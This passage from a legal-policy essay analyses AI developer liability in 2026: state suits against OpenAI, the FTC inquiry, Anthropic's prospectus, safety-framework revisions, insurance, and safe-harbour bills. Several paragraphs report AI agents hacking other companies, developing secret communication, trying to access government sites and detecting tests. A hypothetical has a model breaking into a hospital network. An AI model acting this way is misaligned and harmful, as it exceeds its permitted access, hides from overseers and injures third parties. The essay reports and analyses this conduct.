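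Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each suing in its own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the suits share the theory that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. The suits are not entirely independent of Florida's. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, repeats Florida's language almost word for word in accusing ChatGPT of aiding mass shooters and feigning "human compassion".

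Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, gives the clearest account of the alleged deception. Quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT is a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first". He adds that this trust brought OpenAI more users, more personal data and more revenue. That helps with materiality because it connects the safety message to what people did. But he is describing an overall impression, and "puts safety first" sounds like puffery. Idaho would have a stronger case if it showed that OpenAI had called a particular model suitable for teenagers when its own tests suggested otherwise.

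The allegation about younger children is easier to test. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that, according to AI Weekly, the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children under 13. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. The states will have to produce an advertisement or other statement that gave parents a different impression. Nebraska may depend less on such a statement than the other states, because it is also suing under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act.

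OpenAI will find it hard to say that it hadn't heard of these dangers. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and cited at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A state could use the letter to argue that any false reassurances the company gave afterwards were wilful and deserve higher penalties, although the letter doesn't prove anything about ChatGPT's design.

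Kansas's case covers much more than chatbots and children. Its attorney general, Kris Kobach, describes OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies and developed secret ways of communicating. These incidents are hard to fit into a consumer-protection case, because the July break-in harmed Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI had told people in Kansas. Kobach therefore needs a statement to Kansas consumers that the incidents show to be false, such as a claim that OpenAI kept its agents under control.

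The states are asking for civil penalties, damages and, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Those requests are familiar, but the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Deception law alone would struggle to justify that order. A court that finds a false advertisement usually orders the company to withdraw or correct it. Stopping a line of research would not correct a false statement about teenagers, so the states would probably have to win the order through their public nuisance claims. No court has yet ruled on whether any of the allegations are true.

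### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer. ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that it concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported that the agency also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR's records could show whether a developer's public description of its tests matches what an outside evaluator saw.

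In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the subpoenas request documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The source also expected the agency to seek testimony from top executives. An agency that wanted to compare a company's claims with its conduct would request both marketing materials and incident records, but so might an agency starting a general inquiry. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation.

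The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force that meets the Accord's signatories, so he is in a good position to know what they have promised. It is less clear that he would sue them for breaking those promises, because Engadget describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents in June 2026 and filed them publicly on 26 October. The filing, an S-1, has 335 pages, 93 of which describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gave the reported date of the offering as 16 November.

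Anthropic warns investors that people may sue it over harm caused by its models and that it may not be able to buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Anthropic also says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the draft's warning that models may detect that Anthropic is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

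These press accounts describe the legal danger as a lawsuit over something a model does. They don't mention a warning that customers or investors might sue Anthropic for departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The warnings about safeguards would still help Anthropic in such a suit, because an investor who claimed that the company had promised adequate safeguards would have to explain why it had told buyers that it couldn't guarantee them.

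Those warnings matter more in a first public offering than later, because the 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial offerings. Anthropic would have to rely on an older rule developed by judges, under which specific warnings can make an optimistic forecast too uncertain to mislead anyone. Its filing includes both a forecast and a warning. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic says it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

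A warning protects a company much less if what it warns of has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for telling them that its risks hadn't materially changed when it had already found a flaw exposing users' private data. Anthropic tells investors that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, and Engadget reported in October that the models had already tried to access government sites. A prospectus that presented such incidents as merely possible could mislead investors in the same way. However, Anthropic's incidents were in the news before the offering, so buyers would struggle to show that they didn't know about them.

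Before Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, The State of AI argued that describing AI's dangers as frankly as the company's staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers a useful document, while playing them down might mislead investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company chose to play them down and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Even so, an investor would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden a risk that had made newspaper headlines.

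Frank disclosure creates more legal risk for a company in other kinds of lawsuit. An injured person can use the filing to help prove that the harm was foreseeable, and an attorney general can compare it with the company's advertising. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's statement that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". If the company told parents that its chatbot was good for their children's minds, an attorney general would cite that statement first as evidence of deception.

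### Whether silence pays

Deception law gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company says it tests every model in long conversations about self-harm but skips the test once, while a competitor never runs the test or mentions the subject. The first company has probably deceived its customers. The competitor's product may be more dangerous, but it has made no false statement about the test. The Supreme Court reduced the legal risk of saying nothing in *Macquarie* (2024), which held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission. They can sue over an omission only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

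The competitor still faces some legal risk. If it advertises the chatbot as a companion for teenagers, leaving out a known danger could make the advertisement deceptive. The FTC could also call the product unfair even if the company had said nothing about it, but would have to prove substantial injury and weigh the product's benefits. If the company sells shares to the public, investors can sue under section 11 if it omits a material fact that the rules required it to disclose. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of its prospectus to risks. Its list is shorter than Anthropic's, which would leave it more exposed if it had left out something important.

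Disclosure laws narrow the gap further. California's SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow the safety frameworks they must publish. But those frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't reveal that the competitor had never tested conversations about self-harm, and smaller developers don't have to publish one. A large developer can also comply with a framework that commits it to very little. In 2026, no disclosure law stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause development, which regulators or investors might one day have tried to hold it to.

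## How the risk of being sued changes what developers test and promise

A developer can lower its risk of a deception claim by saying little about its testing. Testing less may also weaken an injury claim against it, because finding a danger creates evidence that the developer knew about it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find.

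### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company that has studied its product's dangers can offer the research to a jury as proof of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan points out that the same research creates "attack surface" for plaintiffs' lawyers. It may help them prove that the product caused the injury, and it shows that the company knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. In *Raine*, the family's most precise criticism of GPT-4o comes from a test of long conversations that OpenAI itself ran and published. Without that test, the family would have needed experts to produce something similar.

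Telling the public can be even riskier. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that people who lose their bank logins to a criminal may never learn that the criminal used AI. If a developer found the theft in its logs and announced it, the announcement could prompt a lawsuit that nobody would otherwise have brought.

Lawsuits over toxic substances create similar incentives, but Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse in AI. Society relies on AI developers to discover what their models can do, because they employ so many of the leading experts. Regulators can also punish makers of cars and chemicals for failing to test for hazards or report them, and he thinks AI developers face nothing comparable. That is less true of catastrophic risks in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to send a state agency their assessments of those risks from internal use of their models, according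 to the law firm ZwillGen. The requirement doesn't cover how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

Cybersecurity provides some evidence that companies respond this way. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in handling data breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports, for fear that plaintiffs would obtain them.

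There is much less evidence about frontier developers, partly because a decision not to run a test seldom becomes public. Developers still publish damaging findings, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. Not knowing about a danger is also an unreliable defence, since a jury can consider what a careful developer would have discovered. Developers therefore probably have the least incentive to avoid standard tests that rivals already run, and the most incentive to avoid open-ended research into dangers that nobody has yet identified.

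### Why strict liability would only partly help

Ramakrishnan thinks that holding developers liable for harm however careful they had been would, at most, partly reduce the importance of evidence of what they knew. Such evidence could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks compensation for other losses alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

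Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because the plaintiff would need to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between letting anyone download a model's weights and keeping the model on its own servers. Server logs could later show that an attacker had used this particular model, whereas victims would struggle to prove that about a downloaded copy. The developer therefore has a legal reason to release the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence, it must also consider that a jury might find that choice careless, but strict liability would remove this deterrent.

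Under negligence, a company's general counsel can also argue for more safety work by telling executives that matching or exceeding best practice in testing and safeguards may save the company from a ruinous judgment. Ramakrishnan says strict liability would remove this argument and leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks. He overstates the contrast a little, because a lawyer could still argue that better safeguards make an accident less likely. But that argument is less persuasive to a company that expects any large accident to bankrupt it.

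The threat of bankruptcy creates another bad incentive under either rule. A developer that learns it has already caused more harm than it can pay for might take greater risks before the trial, hoping to earn enough to stay in business.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the penalties for failing to look for risks. A developer that injured somebody might owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who did not hire those experts could be personally liable. He doubts that even these penalties would be enough and wants the law to require investigation before anyone gets hurt. In 2024, he had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that "command-and-control regulation may be premature".

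### Anthropic's pledge to pause

If lawsuits affect what developers promise, the effect might show in their safety frameworks. The most prominent change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The old pledge always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, although critics often treat it as unconditional.

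| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its models advanced faster than its safety procedures | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | If it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
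| From February 2026 | If it could not make a strong case that a highly capable model was safe, or could not match its rivals' safeguards | It must have a clear lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals can make such a case |

Anthropic's 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changes the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. An April update clarified that Anthropic can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The July version, *Responsible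 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

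Competition is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation. Critics dispute whether the company was protecting its revenue or its influence over safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thinks the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified by blaming competitive pressure, but says its account "doesn't seem wrong". Falling behind would reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its influence, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

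Good evidence supports the technical explanation. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to explain how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This resembles Ramakrishnan's problem, except that here the disincentive comes from the company's own promise.

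Legal exposure is the weakest of the three explanations. Anthropic didn't mention lawsuits in its announcement, and no public evidence shows that they influenced the decision. The new wording makes a broken promise harder to prove, since the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". But Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms, and it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work. A company trying mainly to avoid lawsuits would probably not create so much evidence.

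Those reports could hurt Anthropic badly in court. If it reported that a model was very dangerous and released it because rivals were doing the same, a plaintiff would call that conscious disregard of other people's safety. The rivals' conduct would be a poor excuse under *The T.J. Hooper*. Anthropic might do better arguing causation, if a criminal could have done the same damage with another company's model.

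Revising the policy doesn't change what people understood the old one to promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the rewrite, defends it and points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. He concedes that people could easily think the pledge was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that it was. If an investor or customer had relied on such assurances, the remarks could become evidence of what Anthropic had led people to believe.

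### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. The December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, with no exception for what rivals did. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

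OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's precautions could achieve. This argument is sound when a criminal can switch to the rival's model, but it is weaker when the danger comes from OpenAI's own agents, because a rival's poor containment does not make OpenAI's test environment safer.

The obvious alternative to a legal motive is a commercial one, because the clause lets OpenAI avoid losing customers to a company with fewer restrictions. Technical uncertainty explains less here than it does for Anthropic, since using the clause would require OpenAI to make a difficult assessment of a competitor's model and safeguards from outside. No public evidence suggests a legal motive, but the clause does have a legal benefit. If OpenAI met the conditions and weakened a safeguard, it would be following its framework, so a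 plaintiff couldn't cite the change as a broken promise, although a jury could still find the weaker safeguard careless.

Anthropic's 2024 exception similarly let the company start with strong safeguards and lower them if a rival was careless. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead adds the strictest measures only when it has a clear lead or its rivals have taken them too. Neither company can easily tell whether its condition has been met, because developers keep much of their safety work secret. OpenAI may also drop its clause in the rewrite it planned after the Hugging Face incident.

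### A separate document for California

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic describes it as the framework the law requires, covering how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document. In its February rewrite of that policy, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and address differing legal requirements elsewhere.

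The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. California's definition has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single document would have had to cover both definitions or adopt the state's throughout.

Separating the compliance document from the voluntary policy may also reduce Anthropic's legal exposure under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If only the compliance document counts as the framework the law requires, departing from the voluntary policy wouldn't by itself breach what the state enforces. The protection is incomplete because the law also covers false statements a developer makes anywhere about catastrophic risks and how it manages them. No evidence shows that Anthropic separated the documents for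 this reason, and competition doesn't explain the decision well either.

Separating the voluntary document from the one the law requires limits which commitments the law can preserve. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that under SB 53 transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, the company dropped its pause pledge from the voluntary document. It did so openly and explained why.

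### What insurers could change

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it might reward safety work that a developer would otherwise neglect. It could charge less to a developer that isolates its test agents, require an outside audit before selling a policy, or refuse to cover a model the developer hasn't tested.

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion catastrophe shows how large the reward for safety could be. Under the basic safety regime, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, so an insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $2 billion. The advanced regime halves the risk, so it would cut the premium by about $1 billion, 25 times its extra cost of $40 million. But the developer has no financial reason to buy this policy. Without insurance it can lose only its $5 billion in assets, so its expected loss is $50 million, and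 most of the cover would pay for damage beyond what it could pay itself.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that compulsory insurance would achieve little without liability. An insurer pays only when its customer owes money, so if a safe harbour or weak enforcement shields the developer from liability, the premium will no longer reflect the danger. They also accept that some AI risks are hard to model. An insurer can't offer the right discount if it can't tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk.

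Insurance can make statements about safety more binding. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A developer that exaggerated its testing when applying for insurance could lose its cover in the same way when it needed to claim. Keeping damaging records is still risky for an insured company. California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a company there must pay them itself if its own documents lead a jury to award them.

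Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording for general liability policies that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Because insurers can choose whether to use optional exclusions, their availability doesn't show how many policies contain them.

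Other companies sell specialised cover. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These products come closest to rewarding good practice, but they mainly serve businesses that use AI or build products with it, and they aren't designed for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

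Frontier developers have much less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A year later, Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic losses far larger than even the higher figure. The newspaper also reported that both companies had considered setting aside investors' money to settle large claims, including copyright suits. Such a fund would help pay plaintiffs, but no outside insurer would check the company's safety work before agreeing to cover it.

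## Laws and bills that reward safety practice with legal protection

Insurers can reward careful developers with lower premiums, but legislatures can offer a more valuable reward by protecting them from lawsuits. Several American states have passed or considered laws that make a company harder to sue if it follows an approved safety practice. These laws and bills differ mainly in how much the company has to do and how much protection it gets.

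### From evidence to immunity

The weakest protection is a rule that lets a court treat a safety practice as evidence of care. California adopted such a rule for AI audits in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Ohio gives companies that suffer data breaches an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the company proves that it met certain conditions. Illinois's SB 3444, which has not passed, would give frontier developers immunity from some of the largest claims.

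| Protection | What the developer must prove | What the injured person must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Nothing, though it will want to show that the practice was sound | Negligence, causation and damage | SB 813 as signed |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it holds the required certificate | Enough carelessness to overcome the presumption, plus causation and damage | SB 813 in May 2025 |
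| Affirmative defence | That it met every condition | The ordinary claim, which still fails if the defence succeeds | Ohio's data-security law |
| Immunity | Usually, that it met the conditions | That an exception applies, such as recklessness | SB 3444 |

A presumption of reasonable care may give a developer little extra protection, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It helps more if the statute limits how the plaintiff can rebut it or requires stronger proof than usual. It would also matter if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's suggestion that a developer should have to prove its own care after a plain malfunction, because the presumption would shift that burden back to the plaintiff.

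Affirmative defences and immunities overlap, and the conditions for protection matter more than which name it has. If a defence depends on whether a security programme was reasonable, the company will probably pay for months of document requests and expert witnesses before a judge can rule on it, whereas a case could end within weeks if immunity depends on whether a report was on a website.

### California's SB 813

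Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its successive versions. Under the first version to cover AI, the state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify models. A developer would have had an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if its model was certified when the injury happened.

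An amendment reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. That version stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), and McNerney later dropped the presumption. By June 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and technology trade groups among its opponents. One of them, TechNet, complained that companies would face a different set of "best practices" in each state.

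The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, also drops the commission. A state agency decides which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. The only legal reward left is section 8898.4(b), which the Assembly committee's amendments added. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

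The clause adds little to ordinary evidence law. California judges already admit most evidence that helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact, so a developer accused of negligence could already tell the jury about a proper audit. The clause does make it harder for a judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant, and it stops a developer from arguing that a clean audit settles the case.

The clause might have more effect on product liability. Under *Kim v. Toyota*, a manufacturer facing a strict liability claim can't use industry practice to show that it behaved reasonably. But section 8898.4(b) applies to any action alleging that an AI system caused harm, so a developer could argue that jurors in a strict liability case should hear about its audit. The plaintiff would reply that an audit of the company's conduct is irrelevant to whether the product was defective, and would probably have the better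 argument, because nothing in the text suggests that legislators meant to change the rule in *Kim*.

Plaintiffs can use the clause as well. It covers the fact of an audit regardless of its findings, so a plaintiff could cite an audit that found a fault the developer never fixed. Another provision says that the law does not create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. Because of the word "solely", a plaintiff can still use that failure alongside other evidence.

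Even a clean audit may not prove much about the model. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could approve the controls without testing whether the model is dangerous. It is also unclear which standards count. Legislators removed the commission that would have written them but kept the reference to a standard "identified under this chapter". The agency must identify existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an auditor, and a court may have to decide whether the clause refers to those standards. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq also calls the clause unclear, but says an audit may give developers "some protection". A developer would be safer treating an audit as one more piece of evidence.

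On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward the deadline for the auditors' criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The clause will probably have little effect on lawsuits before then. The order also asked a panel of experts to recommend stronger laws. On 18 November Newsom released the panel's plan in Washington and called it "a template" for federal rules (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026).

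The recommendations his office announced rely on compulsion, not legal rewards. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and have the power to shut down a model in an emergency. The panel also wants California to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still choose and pay its own auditor, which a plaintiff's lawyer would point out to the jury.

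These proposals are not yet law. If the legislature made audits compulsory, companies would no longer need a legal incentive to have them.

### Illinois's SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly, so a careless developer would owe the victims nothing. The bill makes no exception for strict liability, so product liability claims would presumably fail too.

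A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from somebody creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

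To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report of its test results at release. The bill is somewhat stricter than many press accounts suggested, because they left out the requirement to follow the protocol. But the developer writes the protocol itself, and the protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, danger thresholds and cybersecurity. The bill sets no minimum for any of them. The protocol must also describe "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it uses none.

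The condition also ends at release, so a developer that promised to monitor for misuse afterwards and did not would keep its protection unless the plaintiff could prove recklessness. A developer would not need a new protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had sought something comparable in California in August 2025, when it urged Newsom to treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with the state's own rules. The blogger nomadsvagabonds called that request "regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. OpenAI's proposal concerned regulation and, unlike SB 3444, would not have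 stopped injured people from suing.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company backed "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as quoted by Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Weil, who wants strict liability for frontier AI, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Those who prefer ordinary negligence, as Ramakrishnan does, would also have reason to object, because the bill removes negligence liability for the worst accidents.

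OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for the bill, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbour. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", and that OpenAI now endorsed SB 315, a stronger Illinois bill with mandatory audits.

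Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to accept. The main legal effect of SB 3444 is protection from liability, and the protocol and report are the conditions for getting it. A company could hardly support the bill without having a view on that protection. Still, the reversal matters, because OpenAI gave up its public support for a rule that would have protected it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote on it.

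### One careless release under three rules

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model after following its published protocol. The protocol includes no test of how the model behaves during long unsupervised tasks, although two rivals run such a test cheaply. A customer leaves the model working unsupervised on a computer network, and it breaks into a hospital's systems and disables equipment, seriously injuring 120 patients. Assume that a jury would find the developer careless but not reckless, and would award the patients an average of $1 million each.

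Under the common law, the patients would cite the rivals' test and the developer would cite its protocol. The jury would find negligence and award $120 million. SB 813 as signed would not change the legal standard. If the developer had hired an auditor, jurors would also hear about the audit, which might change some of their minds. Under the 2025 version, a certificate would have required jurors to start by assuming that the developer had taken reasonable care, but evidence that it had skipped a cheap test might well have overcome that assumption.

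Under SB 3444 the patients would get nothing. If the same failure had injured 99 people, one short of the bill's threshold, the developer would owe $99 million. A developer sued by 95 patients would therefore have an incentive to find five more, while the patients' lawyers would try to keep the count below 100. The property threshold creates the same problem, since a developer could owe $999 million for damage just below it but be immune if the damage were slightly greater.

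The bill also doesn't explicitly require all 100 injuries to come from one incident, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single event. A developer might therefore try to count the victims of several smaller failures together. If legislators were worried about ruinous judgments, a cap on damages would have avoided this problem and left victims with some compensation.

### Texas, Ohio and the RISE Act

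Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a defence tied to the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The company must substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, and must also discover the violation through its own internal review. It can instead rely on having found the violation through red-teaming or outside feedback. Following the framework is not enough by itself, although people often describe the defence as covering any company that does so.

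This design rewards a company for looking for faults, which Ramakrishnan fears liability will discourage. But the defence applies only to violations of the Texas act, which mostly prohibits people from building or using AI with harmful intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The injured hospital patients would sue for negligence, so the defence would not help the developer in their case.

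Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company that suffers a data breach an affirmative defence to tort claims that its security was inadequate, if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. NIST publishes several of these frameworks. What counts as reasonable depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

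The Ohio model would be hard to copy for frontier AI because it depends on mature standards that outsiders wrote. Cybersecurity had several by 2018. SB 3444 has the same basic structure but lets each developer write its own standard.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in Congress in June 2025, covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the tool's errors if it published a model card and the specification governing the tool's behaviour, and told professionals about the tool's known limits and failures. The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

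Lummis argues that a trained professional who knows the tool's weaknesses can check its work, and that clients can still sue the professional for malpractice. This is a better justification than SB 3444 has, because somebody remains responsible for taking care. It is weaker when no competent doctor would have noticed the error. Lummis's bill would not protect the developer in the hospital case, since nobody there was using the model to give professional advice.

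### Whether such defences succeed in court

There is little sign that companies have won cases with Ohio's defence. It has been available since November 2018, but no prominent reported decision appears to depend on it. Many data-breach suits settle, or fail early because the plaintiffs can't show a sufficient injury, so judges seldom decide whether a company's security was reasonable. The defence may still lower settlements, but outsiders rarely see those negotiations. Texas's AI defence is too new to provide useful evidence.

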